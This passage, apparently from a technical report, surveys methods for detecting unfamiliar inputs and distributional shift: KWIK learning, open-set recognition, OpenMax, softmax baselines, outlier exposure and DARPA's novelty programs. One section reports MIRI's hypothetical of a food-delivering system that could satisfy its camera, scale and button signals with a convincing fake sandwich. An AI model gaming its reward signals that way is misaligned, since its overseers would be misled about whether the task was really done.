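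A learner could satisfy these two conditions by always answering "I don't know", so KWIK also limits the number of such answers in a run to a bound B(ε, δ). Ideally this bound grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

For example, a learner may have to estimate the probability that a biased coin lands heads. It answers "I don't know" while it collects flips, and then predicts the share of heads. The number of flips it needs is

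B(ε, δ) = (1 / 2ε²) × ln(2/δ)

To estimate the true probability to within ε = 0.1, with a failure probability of δ = 0.05, the learner needs 50 × 3.69, or 185 flips after rounding up. Halving ε to 0.05 raises this to 738. Lowering δ to 0.01 with ε still at 0.1 raises it only to 265, so improving accuracy takes more flips than improving reliability.

A KWIK guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs, including the worst one for the learner. Li and colleagues needed this condition because an exploring agent's decisions affect what it sees next. The guarantee therefore also holds under covariate shift, since it doesn't depend on how often each input occurs.

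### Three rules for a slope

The enumeration algorithm is the simplest way to meet these conditions when the list of possible rules is finite and there is no noise. It keeps every rule that fits the observations so far. If the remaining rules all predict the same output for an input, it gives that output. If they disagree, it outputs "I don't know", observes the correct output and deletes the rules that were wrong.

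Suppose a robot has to predict whether it can climb a slope. It considers three rules: the steepest slope it can climb is 10° (rule A), 20° (rule B) or 30° (rule C). The true rule is B.

| Slope | Predictions of remaining rules | Robot's answer | Observation | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | A yes, B yes, C yes | Yes | None | A, B, C |
| 25° | A no, B no, C yes | I don't know | No | A, B |
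| 15° | A no, B yes | I don't know | Yes | B |
| 18° | B yes | Yes | None | B |

The robot could answer correctly about the 5° slope before it knew which rule was true, because every rule it was still considering gave the same answer there. The robot deletes at least one rule after each "I don't know" and never deletes the true one, so it can say "I don't know" at most twice with three rules, and at most |H| − 1 times with |H| rules.

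The list of rules can greatly reduce the number of outcomes a learner has to see. In another example from Li and colleagues, the owner of a bar wants to predict fights. One patron, the troublemaker, starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a second patron, the peacemaker, is there too. Ten patrons can form 1,024 possible groups, and a learner that only memorized outcomes might have to see every one. But there are only 90 ways to choose a troublemaker and a peacemaker, so the enumeration algorithm needs to answer "I don't know" at most 89 times.

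### A rule outside the list

That saving depends on the true rule being on the list. Suppose the climbing robot has narrowed its list to rule B and then meets an icy slope of 15°. All its rules concerned steepness, and none mentioned ice. Rule B predicts that the robot can climb the slope, and no remaining rule gives a different answer, so the robot wrongly answers "yes" without any warning.

More caution at the start would not have helped, because all three rules would have predicted success if the first slope had been icy and at 5°. The algorithm counts a prediction as known when its rules agree, but rules that share a false assumption can all agree on a wrong prediction.

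The limit on "I don't know" answers makes matters worse. Li and colleagues required it to hold even when the true rule lies outside H, and noted that the predictions then need not be accurate. The robot has already used its two "I don't know" answers when it reaches the ice, so it must make a prediction in conditions its designers did not foresee, with no guarantee of being right.

The enumeration algorithm can discover the mistake only if no rule on its list fits the observations, which would show that the true rule is not on the list. For yes-or-no questions, this can never happen under the protocol. The robot receives an observation only when its rules disagree, so at least one rule has predicted "yes" and at least one "no", and some rule will fit whatever the robot observes. A robot that also checked the results of its confident answers could notice the mistake, but only after it had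 slid down the slope.

Novelty in DARPA's sense can make KWIK fail by violating the hypothesis class, which is an explicit assumption about the environment, as ice does here. A learner that memorizes outcomes avoids the problem if its inputs record the ice, because it answers "I don't know" to every input it hasn't seen. But it learns nothing about one slope from another. Any learner that generalizes has to assume something about cases it hasn't observed.

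Li and colleagues listed the case where the true rule is outside H as an open problem. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) calls the assumption that H contains the true rule a major limitation, and addresses learners that cannot represent their environment perfectly. This extension is most useful when the best available rule is nearly right, but on the ice, every rule the robot had was completely wrong.

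### The price of never being wrong

KWIK can be impractical even when its assumption holds. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum consider a learner that must identify the one "yes" among all strings of n binary digits. A KWIK learner has to answer "I don't know" to each new string until it finds the right one, up to 2ⁿ − 1 times, or 1,023 times for ten digits. A learner allowed one mistake can answer "no" until it is wrong, which identifies the string.

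They therefore allow a small number of mistakes. Suppose there are 10,000 rules and the learner may make one mistake. For each input, it counts how many remaining rules predict "yes" and how many predict "no". If the smaller group has at least 100 rules, the learner answers "I don't know", and the correct output eliminates at least 100 rules. Otherwise, it answers with the majority. If that answer is wrong, fewer than 100 rules remain, and the learner can finish with the ordinary enumeration algorithm.

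The machine can say "I don't know" at most 100 times before the mistake and fewer than 100 times after it, compared with a maximum of 9,999 times if no mistakes are allowed. A refinement lowers the total to about 141. Sayedi and colleagues note that the problem resembles the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg you have to try every floor in turn, but a second egg lets you skip floors.

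This trade-off is a good one in applications where a single mistake does little harm, but for a weapon or a vehicle, one mistake may be the event that the "I don't know" was supposed to prevent. The calculation is still valid only if the true rule is on the list.

### Open-set recognition

Researchers in computer vision assumed the opposite, that the list of possibilities is incomplete. A biologist may want software that recognizes one species of fish, but the camera will also photograph other fish, plants and divers, and nobody can collect examples of everything that isn't that species.

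In *Toward Open Set Recognition*, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) gave what they described as the first formal definition of this problem. They began with the support vector machine, a widely used classifier. Its basic form separates two classes with a flat boundary, placed as far as possible from the nearest examples of each. If the boundary separates dogs from birds and frogs, the classifier labels anything on the dog side as a dog, even a raccoon that is far from every dog in the training data.

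They called the region far from the training examples open space, and defined a measure of how much of it a classifier claims:

open-space risk = accepted region far from the training examples / whole accepted region

Suppose a classifier accepts 50 units of area as "dog" within a large bounded region, and only 5 of these units lie near photographs of dogs. The other 45 are open space, so its open-space risk is 45/50, or 90%. If a new boundary reduces the accepted area to 10 units, including the same 5, the risk falls to 5/10, or 50%.

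A classifier that accepted nothing would claim no open space, but it would also be useless. Scheirer and colleagues therefore defined open-set recognition as minimizing a sum:

open-space risk + λ × error on the training data

The number λ determines how much errors on known examples count. A user can also set a fixed limit on one type of error, such as the share of impostors that a face-recognition system accepts.

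To apply this idea, their 1-vs-set machine first trains an ordinary support vector machine, which gives one flat boundary. It then adds a second boundary on the other side of the dogs, so that only inputs between the two count as dogs. Finally, it moves both boundaries inward or outward to reduce the combined risk. In their illustration, the second boundary excludes the raccoon, and adjusting the first excludes an owl.

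The space between two flat boundaries is still unbounded in other directions, so the machine could accept a strange object that lay far from every dog. Scheirer and colleagues described the machine as only a step toward a solution.

They also proposed a measure of how open a recognition problem is:

openness = 1 − √( 2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes) )

The target classes are those the system has to identify. If a recognizer is trained on ten types of vehicle, has to identify all ten, and is tested on those ten plus two others, the openness is 1 − √(20/22), or 4.7%. With 90 others instead of two, it is 1 − √(20/110), or 57%. If the test contains only the ten types from training, the openness is zero.

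Openness is only a rough guide to difficulty because it counts classes without regard to what they look like. Lincoln Laboratory's classifier rejected far fewer images of the unknown Humvee than of the unknown truck, but swapping one vehicle for the other would not have changed the openness. The formula can also give a negative number. For example, a system with one target class, ten training classes and the same ten test classes has an openness of −35%.

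In their main experiment on objects, Scheirer and colleagues compared the 1-vs-set machine with existing support vector machines across two photograph collections, Caltech 256 and ImageNet. They also tested it on matching faces. They reported that the adapted machines were more effective in open-set tests. Photographs from separate collections can differ in style as well as subject, so such a test may measure both robustness and the rejection of unknown classes.

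### OpenMax

By 2016 deep neural networks had become the leading method in image recognition, and they had the same weakness. The last step of most such networks, called SoftMax, turns a score for each class into probabilities that add up to one. Like the calculation for the unknown vehicle, it depends only on how the classes compare. With two classes, scores of 10 and 8 give the first class a probability of 88%, as do scores of 2 and 0.

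Other researchers had also produced "fooling" images, which look meaningless to people but which networks label with near certainty. A threshold on confidence does not stop these. Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, proposed to replace SoftMax with a step called OpenMax, which can be added to a network that has already been trained. It works as follows:

1. For each training image that the network classifies correctly, record the scores of all classes just before SoftMax. This list of scores is the image's activation vector.
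2. Average the activation vectors of each class. The average for hammerhead sharks, for example, also has high scores for other sharks and for whales, because they share visual features.
3. Measure how far the training images of each class lie from their average, and fit a statistical curve, the Weibull distribution, to the largest distances. The curve describes how far an unusual but genuine hammerhead can be from the average.
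4. For a new image, measure the distance to the averages of the few classes with the highest scores. The curve for each class turns this distance into a probability that the image does not belong there.
5. Use these probabilities to adjust the scores and to calculate a probability that the image is of an unknown class. The probabilities of the known classes no longer have to add up to one.

The method uses a separate curve for each class because some classes vary more than others. A fooling image tends to fail the distance test because its maker has raised the score of one class without reproducing the usual pattern of scores across the network's 999 other classes.

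Bendale and Boult give these examples:

| Image | Network's label | SoftMax probability | OpenMax probability of the same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | Baseball | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Fooling image | Baseball | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Rocks | Baseball | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Hammerhead shark | Hammerhead | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Fooling image | Hammerhead | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| A fish of an unknown class | Hammerhead | 0.25 | 0.10 |

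OpenMax makes its large corrections on the two fooling images. Rejecting any label with a probability below 0.5 would have handled the other four correctly with either method. Six images are too few to show how common each case is. In their main experiment, Bendale and Boult tested existing networks on ImageNet's 2012 validation photographs and thousands of fooling and unknown images. OpenMax was significantly more accurate than the plain networks or networks with a confidence threshold. They found that only a small fraction of unknown images produced the low probabilities that a threshold relies on.

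Bendale and Boult acknowledged that OpenMax can miss an unknown type of shark whose activation vector is close to that of a known shark, so it still needs a confidence threshold. It can also miss adversarial images, which are altered almost invisibly to change the network's answer. OpenMax rejected a hammerhead altered to pass as a scuba diver, but it would miss one altered to pass as a great white shark. Bendale and Boult left adversarial images out of the main experiment because the result would have depended on which pairs of classes they chose.

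### What the guarantees cover

If the true rule is in the hypothesis class, a KWIK learner guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that every prediction it makes during a run is accurate to within ε, whatever order the inputs arrive in. A user can therefore know the risk of error before turning the machine on. But the framework provides no way to confirm that the true rule is in the class.

Open-set recognition needs no list of the unknown classes, but its guarantee is weaker. Bendale and Boult prove that OpenMax has bounded open-space risk, which limits how far from the training data a known label can extend. This does not limit the number of errors, because many unknown objects may fall inside the accepted region, as many of the Humvees did in Lincoln Laboratory's test. The result also depends on how distance is measured. Scheirer and colleagues left that choice open, and Bendale and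 Boult used the network's own scores, so two objects that look different to a person can lie close together.

An open-set method could do better on the icy slope than the climbing robot's three rules. If the robot's sensors record ice and its training included only dry ground, the input lies far from the training data, so the robot can reject it. If the sensors record only steepness, the icy slope gives the same reading as any other 15° slope, and neither method gives a warning.

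Both methods also miss a change of rules that leaves the inputs looking familiar, as can happen in chess. An open-set classifier checks only the inputs, and a KWIK learner that has settled on one rule no longer requests the correct answer. Detecting such a change requires comparing predictions with outcomes. The Maryland group's metacognitive loop did this, but without a mathematical guarantee.

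## How civilian AI safety took up distributional shift, 2015 to 2018

While computer-vision researchers worked on open-set recognition, AI safety was becoming a research field with published agendas. An early one was *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, which became the basis of an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. It called for robust AI, meaning AI whose benefits are guaranteed because it does what people want. That goal covered far more than handling unfamiliar data, and the paper's topics included economics, law and computer security.

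Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning, made distributional shift a distinct topic in the discussion of AI safety. In his essay *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015), he argued that AI deserves as much safety engineering as a bridge, and tentatively concluded that it also needs precautions beyond the usual ones.

Steinhardt treated distributional shift as an ordinary engineering problem. Training fits a model to one distribution, and when that distribution changes, the model's performance can become arbitrarily bad. He cited a program for picking out names in text that was 92% accurate on one collection and 58% accurate on another that looked much the same. Engineers also had few practical ways to predict whether a model trained in one situation would work in another. Steinhardt expected machine-learning researchers to agree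 about these problems, but he thought they received very little work compared with making systems more capable.

### The two goals of *Concrete Problems*

Steinhardt also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which drew in part on informal essays by two of its co-authors. Another co-author, Chris Olah, complained in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* that most earlier discussion of AI safety had been hypothetical and speculative, and he wanted to ground the discussion in real machine-learning research.

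Section 7 of the paper sets two goals for a model trained on p₀ and then used on p∗. The model should often perform well on p∗, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or request human input. This report calls these goals robustness and self-assessed competence. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a later agenda that Steinhardt co-wrote, made the division explicit by listing "robustness" (withstanding hazards) separately from "monitoring" (identifying them).

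Amodei and colleagues illustrated distributional shift with a cleaning robot. A robot that has learned to use harsh chemicals on factory floors could do a lot of harm by using them in an office. It might also try to wash an office pet with soap if it has never seen a pet before. Mistakes like these are worse when the system is confident, because nobody gets a warning. A system that manages a power grid might wrongly conclude that a region urgently needs more power, and overload the grid. Safety checks that also rely on machine learning offer less protection than they seem to. For example, a vision system that confirms that a route is clear can itself fail on unfamiliar images.

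### An assumption that nobody can test

Importance weighting could help with the first goal, but only under covariate shift, which Amodei and colleagues considered an untestable assumption. They compared it with the opposite assumption, that classes become more or less common while the typical appearance of each class stays the same.

The second assumption is easier to test than covariate shift. Suppose that half of all trucks have a roof rack but only 10% of cars do. If only the mix of trucks and cars can change, between 10% and 50% of the vehicles in any new place must have roof racks. If unlabelled photographs from that place show roof racks on 70% of vehicles, the assumption is false. Covariate shift allows any share of roof racks, because it restricts only the correct answers. However, the second assumption requires a model of how each class looks, and Amodei and colleagues warned that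 such models can do very badly when they are slightly wrong.

They were more hopeful about methods that model only part of the problem. One of these, unsupervised risk estimation, tries to estimate a model's error rate on new data without labels. It makes assumptions only about the errors, for example that several predictors make mistakes independently, and ignores what the inputs look like.

Suppose that three programs each decide whether a photograph shows a truck, with accuracies a₁, a₂ and a₃. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent,

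agreement of programs 1 and 2 = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

which one can rearrange as

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

On unlabelled photographs from a new place, programs 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66% of the time, and 2 and 3 agree 62% of the time. The left-hand sides are therefore 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.64. If program 1 is better than chance, its accuracy is 90%. The same steps give 80% for program 2 and 70% for program 3.

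The calculation assumes that the programs make mistakes independently, which may not be true. If all three learned from similar photographs, they may all mistake the same sand-covered rocks for trucks. If all their mistakes were identical, they would always agree, and the calculation would put each program's accuracy at 100%. Adding a fourth program gives six agreement rates for four unknown accuracies, so inconsistencies among the rates could reveal some violations of the assumption. They would not reveal identical mistakes, because programs that made no mistakes would also always agree.

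Amodei and colleagues also considered training on several different distributions, hoping that a model that works on all of them would work on a new one. One of the researchers had found that this helped in speech recognition. They still thought it important to test such a model on data very unlike any of its training sets, and to detect situations that the training had not covered.

### What a system should do after a warning

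Detecting a problem is useful only if the system can then do something about it. The natural response is to ask a person, but there may be no time, and it is not always obvious what to ask. A speech recognizer that is unsure about a whole sentence, for instance, would have to work out which part to ask about. When asking is impossible, the system could fall back on a conservative policy. Researchers already had methods for keeping a system within reach of a known safe state, but Amodei and colleagues knew of no work that combined these methods with detecting unfamiliar inputs.

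An agent that can act has more options, such as moving closer to a speaker in a noisy room, trying a risky chemical reaction on a small scale under controlled conditions, or practising listening to accented speech. In 2016 reinforcement learning systems made little use of these options, perhaps because researchers trained them in environments too simple for these options to be useful.

The paper proposed training a state-of-the-art speech recognizer on a standard data set and then testing it on noisy and accented speech. Its transcriptions of this speech could be poor, but its stated confidence would have to match how often it was right, and it would have to perform as well as before on the original data. Existing recognizers were usually overconfident in their wrong transcriptions. As a further step, an agent could use speech as part of a larger task and learn to respond to its own estimates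 of transcription error.

The researchers would choose the noise and accents in advance, so success would not have shown that a speech recognizer could assess itself under an unforeseen change. Amodei and colleagues thought the result would be more convincing if the same method also worked on other tasks, such as image recognition and judging the tone of a text.

### Inductive ambiguity identification

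The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from very advanced AI, took a different approach to the same problem. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) examined how a system could detect that its training data do not determine the correct answer to a new case, and then ask its user. They called this "inductive ambiguity identification", a term from a 2014 MIRI agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. In a set of slides, MIRI illustrated it with a classifier of cat photographs that can answer "true", "false" or "ambiguous".

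Taylor and colleagues used the tank story as a parable. In their version, all the Soviet tanks in the training photographs were in sunlight and all the American ones were under cloud, so the network learned to sort pictures by brightness. They wanted a classifier that would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and request guidance on how to handle them. A detector of unusual inputs could miss a picture of a Soviet tank under cloud, because Soviet tanks and cloudy skies both appear in the training data and only the combination is new.

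They considered several existing approaches:

- A Bayesian classifier keeps a probability for each possible setting of its parameters. If one parameter represents how much brightness matters, the classifier will be unsure about a bright picture of an American tank. This works only if its designers included the right parameter.
- An active learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the data and asks for labels that would rule some out. One label for an American tank in sunlight would eliminate the brightness hypothesis. But most such methods assume that the data will not change after training, which would be false if the Soviets learned about the system and disguised their tanks.
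- Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. An ambiguous picture gets a set with several answers. The method needs new data to resemble old data, and an error rate of 5% was far too high for Taylor and colleagues.

KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning came closest to what the safety researchers wanted, but efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple sets of hypotheses. The agnostic version, which covers cases where no hypothesis in the set is correct, could need exponentially more labels as the number of features grew. If the number of labels doubled with each feature, 20 features would require about a million.

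Taylor and colleagues wrote that the underlying technical challenge was the same as in Amodei and colleagues' work on distributional change. MIRI's version also covered cases where the training data did not determine what the system should be trying to achieve.

### Why it mattered for more capable systems

Researchers at MIRI cared about ambiguity because they thought nobody could write down human values completely, so an advanced system would have to learn what people want from examples. Those examples would leave some cases ambiguous, as the tank photographs did.

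Taylor and colleagues gave the example of a system that learns to put food in a room. Its training data come from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when there is food. An object that only looked and weighed like a sandwich would produce the same three signals as a real one. This matters only once the system can make a convincing fake, and none of its training examples show that the fake is wrong. Greater ability can therefore create a distributional shift even if the outside world stays the same, because the system can now bring about situations that it could not reach in training.

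Mistakes about goals may also be harder to correct than mistakes about facts. Steinhardt pointed out that a system with a false belief will make wrong predictions, which it can detect, whereas a system that has learned the wrong values might never get evidence of the mistake. It could predict everything very well except what its users would approve of.

These concerns explain why MIRI wanted unusually strong guarantees, such as a guarantee that a system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. A system that is right 99.99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in a million decisions, and one mistake could cause serious harm if the system controls something important. Taylor and colleagues also wanted solutions to keep working as systems improved, which ruled out any solution that depended on a system not discovering some fact or strategy.

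MIRI's researchers wanted guarantees that were available only for very simple learners, and a proof about a short list of hypotheses might never extend to a neural network. Amodei and colleagues instead chose problems that they could study in the systems of 2016, and hoped that the results would be useful for both near and distant risks. But tests on existing networks might reveal little about a system that could outwit its testers. MIRI regarded both kinds of work as valuable.

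### Known and unknown unknowns

Mainstream AI researchers also raised the problem. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University made it the subject of his 2016 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The published version, *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich 2017), divides the history of AI into periods. Until the early 1980s, researchers worked mostly on "known knowns", such as chess, where the rules are complete and any uncertainty comes from a lack of computing time. From about 1980 they added "known unknowns", such as a patient's disease, which a program can represent as a variable with a probability. Dietterich believed that AI had now entered a period of "unknown unknowns", aspects of the world missing from a system's model.

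He gave two reasons why a more complete model would not solve the problem. First, nobody can list everything that an action depends on. A car needs fuel and a working battery to start, but it also won't start if there is a potato in its tailpipe. Second, a learned model's error rate rises with its complexity and falls with the amount of training data, so a model of everything would need an enormous amount of data.

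A result that Dietterich described shows how the two kinds of unknown differ. An agent can choose its actions to maximize the average of its worst 10% of outcomes rather than the average of all of them. In his illustration, this raised the average of the worst outcomes from 3.06 to 3.94 but gave up many of the best ones. Other researchers had proved that the same policy is also the best one against an opponent who changes the probabilities in the agent's model, as long as the changes along any course of events multiply to less than 10. The policy therefore protects against wrong probabilities within that limit. It does not protect against events that the model leaves out, because the opponent can only multiply probabilities, and a probability of zero stays at zero. Importance weighting cannot account for a sandstorm for a similar reason.

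Dietterich drew on his own group's work with insects to discuss unknown unknowns. Scientists judge the health of streams by the insects that live in them, and the group had trained a program to recognize 54 types. It did well on test images of those types, but real samples also contain leaves, twigs and other animals, and the program had to assign each of them to one of the 54. The group tried having the program reject images when its confidence was low. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, it rejected more than 20% of the known insects and accepted more than 20% of the new objects.

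The group then tried screening inputs with a separate anomaly detector, which passed an input to the classifier only if its anomaly score was below a threshold. They tested this on letters, with A and B as the known classes and C to Z as the new ones. The detector did better than a method based on the classifier's confidence, but it had to reject half of the As and Bs to miss fewer than 5% of the new letters.

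Distributional shift is easier to detect if a system can wait and compare its latest inputs as a group with an earlier group, because differences too small to see in one input may show up in a hundred. The system keeps answering during this delay.

Dietterich listed five uses of AI in which failures could do great harm: self-driving cars, robotic surgery, stock trading, power grids and autonomous weapons. He favored a treaty to ban autonomous weapons because he worried that a flaw shared by a whole force of robots could make all of them attack the wrong targets. His term for the setting, the open world, was also in civilian use well before DARPA's 2019 call. In a later talk, *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) recalled that Eric Horvitz had titled his 2008 presidential address to the association "Artificial Intelligence in the Open World".

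### The maximum-softmax baseline

A simple method from 2016 gave researchers a common standard for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, cited Amodei and colleagues on the danger of confident errors and asked how much a network's ordinary output could reveal. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the network's scores for the classes, SoftMax gives class k the probability

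p(k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …]

and the detector's score is the largest of these probabilities:

score = max over k of p(k)

A low score means that the input may be unfamiliar or the answer wrong. The score is the same quantity as the confidence m in Chow's 1957 rule. Hendrycks and Gimpel's contribution was to test it systematically on deep networks, with data sets and measures that others could reuse.

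The method only requires a network to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. There was reason to doubt that it would work, because softmax can turn a small lead in the scores into near certainty. Softmax uses exponentials, so adding 2 to a class's score multiplies its weight by about 7.4. A network for handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but it usually gave real digits even higher confidence.

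AUROC measures this difference in ranking. Suppose three familiar images get confidences of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90, and two unfamiliar ones get 0.95 and 0.80. The familiar image has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

In each test, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network on one collection and mixed its test examples with examples from another. These are some of the results:

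| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Average confidence on unfamiliar data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 0.95 |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 0.91 |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 91% | 0.90 |
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 92% | 0.85 |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 62% | 0.95 |
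| Posts from 15 newsgroups | Posts from 5 other newsgroups | 65% | 0.75 |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | Tweets | 81% | 0.80 |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | Blog posts | 93% | 0.61 |

The same score also separated right answers from wrong ones on familiar images, with an AUROC of 0.97 for digits, 0.93 for CIFAR-10 and 0.87 for CIFAR-100.

The network's task was to label each word's part of speech. On blog posts, the method's AUROC was 0.61, only a little better than chance. Blog posts are closer in style to newspaper articles than tweets are, so the method was weakest where the unfamiliar text was most like the familiar text.

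These results are compatible with Bendale and Boult's finding that few unknown images produce low probabilities, because an AUROC of 0.90 is possible even when the confidence on noise averages 91%. Ranking inputs by confidence is useful, but a user who set the threshold at 50% would miss most of the noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that the probabilities are misleading when read directly as confidence.

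*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), which Hendrycks co-wrote, credits the baseline paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and says its method was still hard to beat as a general-purpose baseline. Amodei and colleagues had already used "out-of-distribution" when discussing models that face unfamiliar data.

### Outlier exposure

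The baseline network is not trained on unfamiliar inputs, so any drop in its confidence on them is a by-product of its training. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, advised against adding unfamiliar images to the training because there can be infinitely many kinds, and a network might have to be extremely large to learn them. Their alternative, ODIN, slightly altered each image to widen the gap in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar images. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, ODIN cut the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted from 34.7% to 4.3% in their leading example. However, they adjusted its settings for each source of unfamiliar images, which a user could not do for an unforeseen source.

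Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, showed the network unfamiliar examples anyway. They took a network that had already learned its classes and trained it a little further to minimize

average over familiar examples of [−log f_y(x)] + λ × average over outliers of [H(U; f(x))]

Here f_y(x) is the probability that the network gives to the correct class y. The first term is the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. The second applies to the outliers, which have no correct class. It measures how far the network's output is from U, an even split between all k classes:

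H(U; f(x)) = −(1/k) × [log f₁(x) + log f₂(x) + … + log f_k(x)]

With ten classes, a network that gives an outlier 10% for each class has a penalty of 2.30, the lowest possible. If it gives one class 99% and splits the rest evenly, the penalty is 6.12. Training therefore pushes the network to spread its probability evenly across classes for outliers, and the detector then uses the maximum softmax probability as before. Hendrycks and colleagues set λ, the weight of the second term, to 0.5 for images and 1 for text. These values hardly affected accuracy on familiar data.

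Their experiments used three kinds of data: the familiar examples, the outliers for training, and other unfamiliar examples for testing. For the CIFAR networks, the training outliers came from a collection of 80 million small pictures from the web, minus the pictures that also appear in CIFAR. The test sets included textures, scenes, house numbers and artificial noise, with one unfamiliar example for every five familiar ones. The results are averages over several test sets and ten runs:

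| Familiar images | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, with outlier exposure | False alarms, baseline | False alarms, with outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.980 | 1.000 | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.649 | 0.922 | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (365 types of scene) | 0.665 | 0.906 | 63.5% | 28.2% |

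The false-alarm columns give the share of familiar images that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Text classifiers also improved. The AUROC of a network that judged the tone of film reviews rose from 0.616 to 0.893 with sentences from Wikipedia as outliers.

A high AUROC can still mean many false alarms for people to check. If a CIFAR-10 classifier processes 10,000 images, of which 100 are unfamiliar, the baseline would flag about 3,455 familiar images in order to catch 95 of the unfamiliar ones. Outlier exposure reduces this to about 940, which is still about ten false alarms for each unfamiliar image caught.

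Hendrycks and colleagues also tested a modern version of Bishop's approach, which flags inputs with a low p(x). They trained a model of p(x) on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested it on images of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.158, far below chance, because the model usually assigned higher probability to the house numbers than to the photographs. Outlier exposure raised the AUROC to 0.758. A method that works for a few measurements from an oil pipeline can therefore fail badly on images with thousands of pixel values, even when the model is advanced.

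### Outliers that nobody collected

One objection to outlier exposure is that it makes the network familiar with the outliers used in training. A network that has learned to be unsure about textures and street scenes may still be confident about something that no one thought to include. Lincoln Laboratory's radar system had the same limitation in the 1990s, when engineers trained one of its tests on examples of false targets.

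Hendrycks and colleagues' main reply was that their detectors improved on kinds of data absent from the training outliers. The house-number network was trained with only natural images as outliers, yet its AUROC on a set of icons and emojis rose from 0.964 to 0.998. This is evidence of generalization, although the baseline left little room for improvement. The evidence from scenes and textures is weaker because the outliers came from a collection of 80 million web pictures, which probably contains many similar ones. The network may therefore have been trained on the same subjects, though not on the test pictures themselves.

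Their other experiments showed that the choice of outliers matters. When they made outliers by adding noise to familiar images, the network memorized the noise and got no better at detecting anything else. Using CIFAR-10 as the outliers for a CIFAR-100 network hardly helped either. Variety mattered more than quantity, and 50,000 pictures from the web collection worked almost as well as all of it. They also compared real outliers with images from a generator that another group had designed to produce difficult examples. On CIFAR-10, the generated images raised the AUROC from 0.881 to 0.896, while real ones raised it to 0.972.

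If the outliers used to train a network on text differed from the familiar text in some superficial way, the network could learn to use that difference to tell them apart, much as the network in the tank story used the weather. Detection improved significantly when the outliers were more like the familiar text. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave the hardest outliers more weight, detection improved on the hardest anomalies but became slightly worse on simple noise.

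Unfamiliar inputs that closely resembled the training data remained difficult to detect. The model of p(x) for CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.524 on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of different classes. For example, CIFAR-100 has pickup trucks, while CIFAR-10 has trucks and cars. Outlier exposure raised the AUROC to 0.685, but when the improved detector was set to catch 95% of the CIFAR-100 photographs, it also flagged 90% of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

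## DARPA's novelty and competence programs since 2019

Outlier exposure and earlier methods helped a classifier flag an unfamiliar picture or sentence. In March 2019 DARPA set a harder goal for its SAIL-ON program, which ran until 2023. The agency wanted an AI system that notices a change in its world and then finds a way to continue its task. DARPA also announced CAML that year, a program on machines that estimate their own competence.

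The Defense Sciences Office, which ran SAIL-ON, expected AI to spread through military operations, from decision support to autonomous machines, and considered it essential that such AI could recognize novel situations and respond well to them. Its call for proposals explained why earlier AI had not managed this. Expert systems, which follow rules supplied by specialists, were brittle and expensive to update as the world changed. Case-based reasoning was meant to adapt old solutions to new situations, but in practice it only retrieved similar old cases. AlphaGo Zero and Libratus, which play Go and poker, learned from huge numbers of games whose rules never changed. Developers of autonomous vehicles handled surprises by collecting data from many more miles of driving and retraining their systems.

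Retraining is reasonable for a car company, which can collect data from a whole fleet and send out a new version. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) excludes this kind of adaptation from its subject. It requires the system to recognize and adapt to the change by itself, in real time and with little experience of it.

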